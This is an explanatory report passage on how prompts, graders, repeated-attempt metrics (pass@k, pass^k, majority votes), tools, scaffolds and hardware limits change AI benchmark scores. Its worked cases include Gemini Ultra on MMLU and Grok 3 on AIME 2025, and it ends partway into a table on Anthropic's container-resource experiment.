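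Even the order of the solved examples can affect a model's score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* gave the smaller Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its score on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This was a small experiment on one model, but few launch announcements would include the order the developer used.

### How often prompts change the ranking

If a change of prompt raised or lowered every model's score equally, it would not affect comparisons. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested whether this happens with 15 small open models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They ran each model with no solved examples and with two, using 16 combinations of wording and option order in each case. They then checked which model scored higher in each of 270 pairs.

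In 221 pairs, the same model was clearly ahead in both settings. In 33, at least one of the gaps was too small to tell which model was ahead. In the remaining 16, a different model was clearly ahead in each setting. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B with no examples and 16.6 points ahead with two.

Most rankings therefore stayed the same, and 15 of the 16 reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B. At least on ARC-Easy, that model looked much worse than its rivals because of how the prompt presented the examples. When Li and Ni put both examples in the same message as the question, the model scored about 67%. When they presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation, it scored 89%, about as well as with no examples.

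Averaging over the two settings hid the problem by producing a single winner in 15 of the 16 reversed pairs. Li and Ni also compared each model with itself, giving one copy half of the prompt variants and the other copy the rest. In 18.7% of these trials, the averaged results showed one copy as better.

Li and Ni gave every model the same prompts, but a developer can choose the prompt that suits its own model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search. When bge-large received its best prompt and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third of six. When one model received its best prompt and the others received their worst, any of the six could take first place, including the one that normally came last. Giving competitors their worst prompts is deliberate manipulation, but a developer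 could use the best prompt for its own model and leave the others on their defaults without intending to mislead.

### The grader

To measure how much the marking alone can change a score, *Inference for Reasoning Models* took a single set of Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems and marked them with three simple programs:

| Rule for finding the answer | Marked correct | Score |
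|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the text | 1,192 | 90.4% |
| Take the number after a fixed marker | 1,159 | 87.9% |
| Look for phrases such as "answer is", or an equals sign | 720 | 54.6% |

The second program missed some correct answers that came after the marker. The third often took a number from the middle of the working as the answer. The model's text was identical in all three cases, so the 35.8-point spread came entirely from the grading.

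The grading method matters most when models phrase their answers differently. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) asked three open models whether each of 100 short texts was positive or negative. When answers had to match the correct label almost exactly, Llama-3.1-8B led with 93%, followed by Qwen2.5-14B with 90% and Llama-2-13B with 58%. When they first extracted the label from each answer, Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 93%, but Qwen2.5-14B rose to 96% and took the lead, and Llama-2-13B rose to 91%. The remaining differences were not statistically significant, so Llama-2-13B may have been about as good as the others.

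When the grader is a language model, the choice of model can affect the score. Scale AI's MultiChallenge benchmark tests whether a model correctly uses earlier messages in a long conversation. Its default grader is OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI used o3-mini instead, saying that GPT-4o often misgraded answers and that o3-mini was more accurate on the samples OpenAI had inspected. GPT-5 scored 69.6% with o3-mini as the grader.

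OpenAI openly gave a sensible reason for changing the grader from GPT-4o to o3-mini. It used o3-mini for every model in its table, so the change does not explain GPT-5's lead over o3 (69.6% to 60.4%). But OpenAI called GPT-5's score a new record, and the announcement gives no rival's score under the same grader. A rival's score from GPT-4o would not be comparable, since OpenAI's own complaint was that GPT-4o marks differently.

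The wording of the grader's instructions can also affect the grading. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models chose the better of two answers to each of ten questions, using two versions of the instructions that meant the same thing. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both versions for eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Ten questions are too few to estimate precisely how often rewording changes a model's choice. Choosing the better answer is also harder than checking an answer against a known solution, where model graders seem more consistent.

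The automatic tests in programming benchmarks can fail correct solutions and pass incomplete ones. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro after auditing SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. After a review by AI agents and experienced engineers, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, and others are too weak.

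The best score on those tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks. Using the same tests for every model does not fix this. One model may pass an overly strict test by luck, and a more careful model gets no credit for finishing work that a weak test never checks.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

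Many of the large effects above come from small models and crude scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring causes most of the variation. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, they first scored the four open models by the probability they gave each option. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. When the models instead wrote their answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash checked them against the correct ones, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's scores across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5.

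The rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models finish in the same order under every prompt and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of competition mathematics problems, grading with a program that recognised equivalent forms of an answer gave results as stable as grading with a model.

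This is strong evidence against scoring by probabilities, and it weakens some of the earlier results, such as those of Li and Ni, who took the most probable letter as each model's answer. But better grading did not remove every effect. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. When people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of those questions, the verdict was the same under all 12 prompts for only 52% of the questions. The questions are very hard for a model of that size, and many of its answers may be guesses that change easily.

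*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by altering questions without changing their meaning. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging change to individual words, such as adding typos or splitting words, lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. A single type of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

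Those figures overstate how much prompt differences should affect a comparison of two labs' tables, because labs do not add typos to their questions. Rewording is closer to how their prompts differ. The most damaging rewording lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. However, Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, whereas launch tables usually show a model at a high setting. They also ran each test only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

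Models that reason at length before answering seem to be less sensitive to prompting. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that better prompts changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. Small open models gained most, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini gained little. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found no clear effect when it tested gpt-oss under different GPQA-Diamond settings.

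A developer's score can also differ from an outside test of the same model. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning mode. Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. It attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often do not report their prompts. When Epoch AI later checked eight newer models, it found no gap nearly as large.

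For a current reasoning model on a multiple-choice test, a difference in prompts could explain a gap of one or two points but is unlikely to explain a gap of 10. On agent benchmarks, where the setup matters more, developers often write instructions for a particular model. Anthropic added a passage to the τ-bench instructions that encouraged Claude to write down its thoughts as it worked. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt about checking its solutions thoroughly, though the same prompt had not helped o3. OpenAI's announcement does not give GPT-5's score without that prompt, so readers cannot tell whether the prompt added more than the 0.4 points that separated GPT-5 from Opus 4.1.

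## How many attempts each model was given

Two developers can use the same questions, prompts and grading and still publish scores that mean different things if one model had a single attempt at each question and the other had 32 or 64. Developers usually disclose the number of attempts, but in labels such as "pass@1" or "cons@64" that few readers outside the field know.

### Five ways to score repeated attempts

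A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. An evaluator who runs a model several times on every question can turn the results into a score in at least five ways:

- pass@1 is the share of questions that the model solves on a single attempt. Evaluators often average it over several runs to reduce the effect of chance.
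- pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share for which all k attempts succeed.
- cons@k, also called majority vote or maj@k, is the score when the most common of k answers counts as the model's answer.
- Best-of-n is the score when the model writes n answers and a selector, such as a second model or a simple rule, picks one to submit without knowing which is correct.

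Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it can't be lower than pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, so it can't be higher than pass@1. Choosing one answer from several attempts, by vote or with a selector, can raise or lower the score.

The usual way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the programming benchmark HumanEval. The evaluator makes n attempts at each question, where n is at least k, and counts the number of correct ones, c. For each question,

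pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all fail. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k and gave the matching formula:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

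Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a question and 3 are correct. There are 45 possible pairs of attempts, of which 21 contain two failures and 3 contain two successes. For this question, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%.

Calculating pass@2 as 1 − 0.7² = 51% and pass^2 as 0.3² = 9% from the 30% success rate gives biased estimates. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. It also overestimates pass^k on average.

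The number of attempts behind a published pass@k also varies. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of StarCoder, an open coding model, made 200 attempts per problem with open models but only 20 with models available only through a company's online service. The pass@k formula is correct on average for both, but 20 attempts give a noisier estimate and are too few to calculate pass@100.

### Two models that both score 40%

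Suppose two hypothetical models both have a pass@1 of 40%. Model A solves the same 40% of the questions on every attempt and never solves the rest, while Model B has a 40% chance of solving any question on each attempt.

| Measure | Model A | Model B, if its wrong answers all differ | Model B, if its wrong answers are all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| pass@10 | 40% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
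| pass^10 | 40% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| cons@10 | 40% | 96% | 27% |

Extra attempts make no difference to A. B fails a question ten times in a row with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so in ten attempts it almost always succeeds at least once but almost never succeeds every time.

The effect of a vote on B's score depends on whether B repeats its mistakes. If every wrong answer is different, the correct answer needs to appear only twice in ten attempts to win. If B makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, that answer gets about six votes out of ten and usually wins. Adding attempts then lowers B's score, to about 5% with 64 attempts.

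The first row of the table is not enough to work out the lower rows, because converting one measure into another requires results for each question. Launch announcements rarely include those results.

Real models fall between A and B. In 2024, Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks, in which a model handles requests such as returns and exchanges from a simulated customer. It completed about 61% of the tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. A model like A would have stayed at 61%, and a model like B would have dropped to 0.61⁸, or 2%. GPT-4o could therefore do some of the tasks reliably and others only sometimes. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency by dividing the share of tasks completed on all k attempts (pass^k) by the share completed on one (pass@1). A perfectly consistent model would score 1, and GPT-4o scored about 0.4.

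The 2021 version of OpenAI's coding model Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100, measured by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues show three of the problems, which the model had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving on one attempt. Over 100 attempts, the chance of solving the third at least once rises to 39%, while the chance for the first can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

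A score of 70.2% is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 100 programs works. The paper tested how much the method of choosing matters, using Codex-S, a version with further training. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems on one attempt and 77.5% when the benchmark's own tests picked the best of 100 programs. Choosing the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token gave a score of 44.5%, about a sixth of the possible gain. Choosing by total probability instead could do slightly worse than picking at random.

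Developers can also tune a model for the measure they intend to publish. For a smaller version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that low randomness gave the best pass@1 and much higher randomness gave the best pass@100, because varied attempts are more likely to include a success. A model tuned for one measure may therefore score lower on the other than it could.

### Gemini Ultra on MMLU

In December 2023, Google presented its new model, Gemini Ultra, as the first to outperform human experts on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. *Gemini* (2023), the company's technical report, gives the model's score as 90.0%. The benchmark's creators had estimated the experts' score at 89.8%. The report lists the previous best result as 86.4%, OpenAI's figure for GPT-4.

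GPT-4 had earned its 86.4% with a 5-shot prompt and one answer per question. Google had used a new method that it called uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought:

1. The model answers the question 32 times, reasoning in steps each time.
2. If enough of the 32 answers agree, the most common one becomes the model's answer.
3. If they don't, the model falls back on a single answer without step-by-step reasoning, choosing the most probable token at each point (a "greedy" answer).

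Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using a validation set, a group of questions reserved for such adjustments. The idea is that step-by-step reasoning can lower accuracy on questions where the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Google also ran GPT-4 itself and published the results in the same report, so a reader can compare the two models under several methods:

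| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot, one answer (GPT-4's score from OpenAI) | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| One greedy answer, both run by Google | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| Plain vote of 32 answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% | about −2.3 |
| Uncertainty-routed vote of 32 answers | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |
| Routed vote for Ultra, 5-shot for GPT-4 | 90.0% | 86.4% | +3.6 |

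The last row is the comparison in the report's main text. When both models use the routed vote, Ultra's lead shrinks only from 3.6 points to 2.7, so the mismatch alone does not explain the result. But the routed vote is the only matched method under which Ultra was ahead, and Google invented that method. The claim about human experts also depends on the routed vote, since Ultra scored no more than 85.0% under any other method.

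Combining two methods that score 84% and 85% can produce 90% if they fail on different questions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the 32 answers mostly agree on 80 and disagree on the other 20. On the 80, the vote gets 76 right and the greedy answer gets 70. On the 20, the vote gets 9 right and the greedy answer gets 14. The vote then scores 85 in total and the greedy answer 84, but using the vote for the 80 and the greedy answer for the 20 scores 76 + 14 = 90. These counts are invented, but they match Ultra's three scores. GPT-4 scored no higher with the routing than with the plain vote.

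The 90.0% was a real result. The method does not use the correct answers to the test questions, and a customer willing to pay for up to 33 answers per question could use it too. But someone who asked Ultra each question once would have got a result closer to 84%, slightly below GPT-4's.

A vote also widened Ultra's lead on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. The report's introduction gives Ultra's score as 62.4%, more than 5 points above the previous best, 56.8% for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images. Ultra's score came from a vote among 32 answers, while GPT-4V's came from a single attempt. Ultra scored 59.4% on one attempt, so more than half of its lead came from the vote. The report also lists Ultra as ahead in five of the benchmark's six subject areas, all except science. With one attempt each, GPT-4V was ahead in business too, which left Ultra ahead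 in four.

Google's own tables include all of these figures and their labels. A careful reader could find the single-attempt results, but someone who read only the headline numbers could easily miss them.

### Grok 3 on AIME 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar comparison when it launched Grok 3 in February 2025. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025 "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. One advantage of using it was that the questions were only about a week old, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

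xAI's chart compared this result with 86.6% for o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model at its highest effort setting. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, that figure came from MathArena, an independent site that tests models on new competitions, and was a pass@1 score. xAI had also published pass@1 scores for its own models:

| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 answers |
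|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not shown |

Grok 3 scores 6.7 points higher than o3-mini-high when its vote over 64 attempts is compared with o3-mini-high's single attempt, but 9.3 points lower when each model gets one attempt. The vote also changes the order of xAI's own two models, because Grok 3 mini scores higher than Grok 3 with one attempt but lower with 64.

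Voting suits this exam because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can scatter across many values, as in the favourable case for model B.

Nobody can calculate what o3-mini-high would have scored with a vote. Its pass@1 was 86.6%, so its score under a large vote could be anywhere from about 73% to 100%. It would be 73% if the model solved about 73% of the questions every time and gave the same wrong answer to each of the others slightly more than half the time. A gain is more likely than a loss. The vote added 8.8 points to Grok 3 mini and 16 to Grok 3, and o3-mini-high needed 6.7 to draw level with Grok 3.

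Some early coverage took the chart at face value. Beebom's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 3; Reasoning Model Beats o3-mini and DeepSeek R1* reported that Grok 3 did "much better" than competing reasoning models on AIME 2025.

OpenAI employees objected publicly. LatestLY (2025) quotes one of them, Boris Power, as writing that Grok 3 is "genuinely a decent model, but there is no need to oversell". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", and posted a chart for the previous year's exam, AIME 2024.

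Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had drawn similar charts. When OpenAI (2025) launched o3-mini that January, its AIME 2024 chart used shading to show the results of a majority vote of 64 answers. The company had used the same shading for its earlier o1 models and explained it in a caption, a detail that Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post *OpenAI's o3* (2024) describes as commonly missed.

According to Data Phoenix, the reply was that OpenAI's chart showed o3-mini-high with one attempt beating an older OpenAI model, o1, even when o1's answers were chosen by vote. OpenAI had therefore given the advantage to the model it wanted to show as weaker, while xAI had given it to the model it wanted to show as stronger. This is a good answer to Babuschkin because, although the two charts looked alike, only OpenAI's conclusion would still hold if both models had one attempt.

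The MathArena figure is also ambiguous. The site asks each question four times, and Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025) describes the site's accuracy column as the share of questions that a model answered correctly all four times. If so, 86.6% is a pass^4 score, and o3-mini-high's lead on pass@1 is at least as large as the table suggests. Data Phoenix's reading is probably correct, since OpenAI later listed o3-mini at 86.5% on the same exam, although in a chart that mainly shows results with tools.

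xAI may still have been ahead in some areas. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode outperformed o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, GPQA and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

### Parallel attempts inside a product

Some products now make several attempts on the user's behalf. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it included a "heavy" version in which several agents work on the same problem together. That version cost $300 a month, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), and the regular version cost $30, according to Scientific American.

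Scientific American also reports three scores for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge. The model scored 25.4% on its own, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% in the heavy version, so adding agents raised the score by 5.8 points beyond the gain from tools. The highest score is 19 points above the lowest, so a rival's score could be well above one Grok 4 result and well below another.

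The label "pass@1" does not reveal this kind of repetition. A heavy version returns one answer per question, so its developer can correctly call the score pass@1, even though several agents worked on the answer. If customers can buy that version, its score is a fair measure of the product. It is weaker evidence that one lab's underlying model is better than another's, unless the rival's model also had several agents. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* gives a composite score for mathematics competitions, based only on independent tests. Grok 4 scored 88% and the previous best models scored 85%, which Epoch AI called "a small step forward".

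A model can also use more computing within one attempt by reasoning for longer, which likewise leaves the label unchanged.

### Humanity's First Exam

Most launch announcements show what a model can do on one attempt or at its best. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers tested 18 models from several companies and published the benchmark on 24 November 2026.

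The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each consisting of one original question and three close variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variants change details such as the wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues apply pass@4 and pass^4 to whole families, so pass^4 requires a model to be consistently right across repeated runs and variants.

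| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Whether the exam separates these models depends on the measure. They are tied on family pass@4 and within about two points on pass@1, but their scores span 12 points on family pass^4. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the model that scored 92.4%. Weaker models were much less consistent. One scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4 but only 18.6% on family pass^4.

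Simple arithmetic explains much of the drop for the best models. A model that makes random mistakes on 3% of its answers gets four in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the time. A drop of that size doesn't require any weakness beyond the 3% error rate. The mistakes were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of them. Giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text.

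Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, so the exam contains far more troublesome questions than everyday use would. The figures therefore do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the questions may also lean slightly towards the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models. Kelly and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI, and GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than any of the models they used for the selection. Still, a gap of a few points between companies on this exam may partly reflect how they chose the questions.

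### Which measure suits which decision

Pass@1 is the natural measure for someone who will ask a question once and use the answer. It is also the best default for comparing labs, because more developers publish it than any other measure and it doesn't depend on a voting rule or a selector.

Yao and colleagues recommend pass@k for discovery, where a user can make many attempts and check which one worked. A programmer with a good set of tests can do this, and so can a mathematician with a proof checker. An official assessing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack should also look at pass@k, since an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once. In both cases, k should be roughly the number of attempts the person could make.

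A company that wants an agent to handle refunds without supervision needs to know the model's pass^k, because it can't give each customer eight attempts and keep the best one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for measuring this consistency, partly because errors can build up over its long conversations. A model with a slightly lower pass@1 can be the better purchase if it fails only on a few kinds of task that the company can hand to its staff.

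Scores from votes and selectors suit a buyer who would run the vote or selector and pay for the extra answers. They can mislead when only one side of the comparison gets that advantage. In the Gemini and Grok cases, readers could avoid this problem by comparing the models on a measure that the developer had published for both. Google's tables included single-attempt MMLU scores for Ultra and GPT-4, and xAI's announcement included single-attempt scores for Grok 3 and o3-mini-high. OpenAI's model scored higher in both cases.

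## Which tools, agent software and machines were used

Two models that each get one attempt at the same question still face different tests if only one can search the web. One model may also run inside software that its developer has tuned for the task, or on a machine with more memory.

### Scores with and without tools

The most common tools are web search and code execution. Search gives a model facts that were missing from its training or that it recalls badly. Code execution lets the model write and run a short program, which is more reliable than doing a long calculation in text.

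Tools can raise a model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 56.8% for the model without tools and 64.7% with them, a difference of 7.9 points. Tools added 13.2 points to the score of xAI's Grok 4 on the same exam.

The label "with tools" can cover many differences in setup. Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and call its other tools from inside that code. The software also condensed the model's earlier work every 50,000 tokens, so the model could work for up to 3 million tokens. Some of the 7.9 points may therefore come from being able to work for longer.

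A model with search may also find the answers online. Epoch AI warns that an agent may come across the original dataset or a site that has copied part of it, and that evaluators have to keep updating their blocklists. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, review every transcript. Anthropic counted any answer retrieved from such a site as wrong. A developer that checked less carefully could get a higher score with the same tools.

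In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Suppose a rival model scores 65% without tools. If tools helped Fable 5.2 as much as they helped Mythos Preview, it would score 66.3% without them and lead by 1.3 points. If they helped as much as they helped Grok 4, it would score 61% and trail by 4 points. The two published scores would not show which model was ahead.

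Fable 5.2's score is also not comparable with the 68% that Artificial Analysis reported for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. That score is from HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam's creators, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The two models answered different sets of questions, so the 6.2-point difference cannot show which is better. Scores on the two versions will be easy to confuse for some time, because many older announcements give scores on the original exam, while Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists it as a legacy test and HLE-Diamond as a current one.

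Giving an agent more tools does not always improve its results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

### What the scaffold contributes

Besides providing the tools, a scaffold controls how much of the earlier work the model sees at each step and when the run ends. It may also do part of the task itself.

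*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes an extreme case. In ComtradeBench, an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. The benchmark's original scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the records. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

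The researchers then left those steps to the model and checked the submitted records against the correct ones. Eight models scored between zero, for two older open models, and 0.974 out of 1, for Claude Fable 5. Better grading alone would not have separated the models, because all seven in a follow-up test submitted identical records under the original scaffold. The zeros partly reflect a clerical problem, since one of the two models downloaded most of the records but submitted an empty file.

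The same paper's τ-bench test, in which GPT-4o's rank depended on the scaffold, used four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. The full results on its 15 retail tasks were:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Few-shot | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Act | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| ReAct | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

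The shift of 0.267 that the paper emphasises is GPT-4o's drop from ten tasks solved with the tool-calling scaffold to six with ReAct, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before each action. GPT-4o solved six tasks only with tool calling and two only with ReAct. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur 29% of the time. The corresponding figures for Sonnet and Haiku are 38% and 45%, so none of the three differences is statistically significant. Sonnet solved 13 tasks instead of 11 when the researchers repeated its tool-calling test unchanged. The best evidence for a real effect is that all three models did worst with ReAct.

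The gap was much larger on ARC-AGI-3. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra achieved the 99.9% that OpenAI announced in the company's own scaffold, but scored 62.7% in the standard one, which favours no company. A rival that scored 70% in the standard scaffold would be about 7 points ahead of Astra under the same conditions, but would look about 30 points behind in a table that used OpenAI's figure. The benchmark also looks saturated in OpenAI's scaffold but far from saturated in the standard one.

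### How large scaffold effects usually are

Other studies have found effects ranging from almost nothing to more than 50 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified in xAI's scaffold than in the public scaffold SWE-agent. Epoch AI found similar differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

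Part of such a gap can come from how well the evaluator connected the scaffold to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. A developer that tests a rival's model in unfamiliar software could underestimate the model's score by many points without noticing.

Differences between established coding scaffolds seem to be smaller. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared scaffolds running the same model and found differences of 0 to 8 points in the share of tasks solved. Only the largest difference was statistically significant. The amount of text the model processed per solved task varied far more, by a factor of up to 40. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark covered in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with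 one model and by 16.8 points across twelve models with one scaffold. Most of those results came from single runs, so chance may account for part of both ranges.

Rankings can also stay the same when the scaffold changes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks in three settings: all in Claude Code, each in its own developer's scaffold, and all in the open-source OpenCode. The models finished in the same order in every setting, both by the best of three runs and by the average. The scaffold mainly affected how consistent the runs were, especially for Kimi.

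These studies suggest that a scaffold affects scores most when a developer has built it for a particular model or benchmark, or when an evaluator has connected it badly. Two mature, general-purpose scaffolds usually give closer results, but even a 5-point difference is larger than many of the leads in launch announcements.

Readers cannot correct for this by subtracting a standard amount. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and neither scaffold was better for all of them. A score therefore belongs to the pair of model and scaffold. The best pair in that study also changed with the subject:

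| Pair | Biology | Chemistry and materials | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 54.5 | 61.2 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 51.5 | 67.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code | 44.4 | 52.0 | 57.2 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba could each claim first place in one subject. Only Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max, in the last two rows, were run with the same scaffold, so they are the only models that can be compared under the same software. The gaps between them might still be different in Codex.

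### Open competition or one scaffold for all

Benchmarks deal with this problem in two main ways. The first is to accept results from many scaffolds and list each model with the scaffold it used, as the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench does. This suits a buyer who wants the strongest available combination. Models are harder to compare this way, partly because, as Epoch AI notes, some scaffolds set or change how long a model reasons in ways that evaluators cannot see or correct.

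Epoch AI's model pages show only the best Terminal-Bench result for each model. This is a reasonable estimate of what the model can do, but it favours models that more teams have entered, because each entry is another chance of a lucky run or a well-matched scaffold.

SWE-bench has an open leaderboard and a separate comparison in which every model uses the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The model gets a coding problem and a command line, with no special tools. The maintainers do not tune this scaffold to raise scores, according to SWE-bench's website, but they do update it. Version 1 extracts commands from the model's text, while version 2 has the model issue them in a structured format. The maintainers warn that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

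*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a new set of results that the maintainers published that month. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 with 75.8% each. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.6%, and OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.2, scored 72.8%. By then, the highest score on the same 500 problems in any setup was 80.9%, so a minimal scaffold may understate what the best models can do.

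Willison points out that using the same instructions for every model makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the quality of each company's own scaffold. The comparison also omitted GPT-5.3-Codex, which he considered OpenAI's best coding model, possibly because outside developers could not yet access it. The results were therefore stronger evidence about the models tested than about which company was ahead.

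### Anthropic's experiment with computing resources

How well an agent writes and runs programs also depends on the machine it uses. Anthropic reported in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) that it discovered this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard.

Each Terminal-Bench task runs in a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own share of processing power and memory. The benchmark recommends an amount for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down any container that went over it, even for a moment. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the system, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. The official leaderboard used a different service, which let containers go over the recommended amount briefly.

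Anthropic then tested six settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all. It used the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks throughout.

| Limit on resources | Tasks with infrastructure errors | Change in score |
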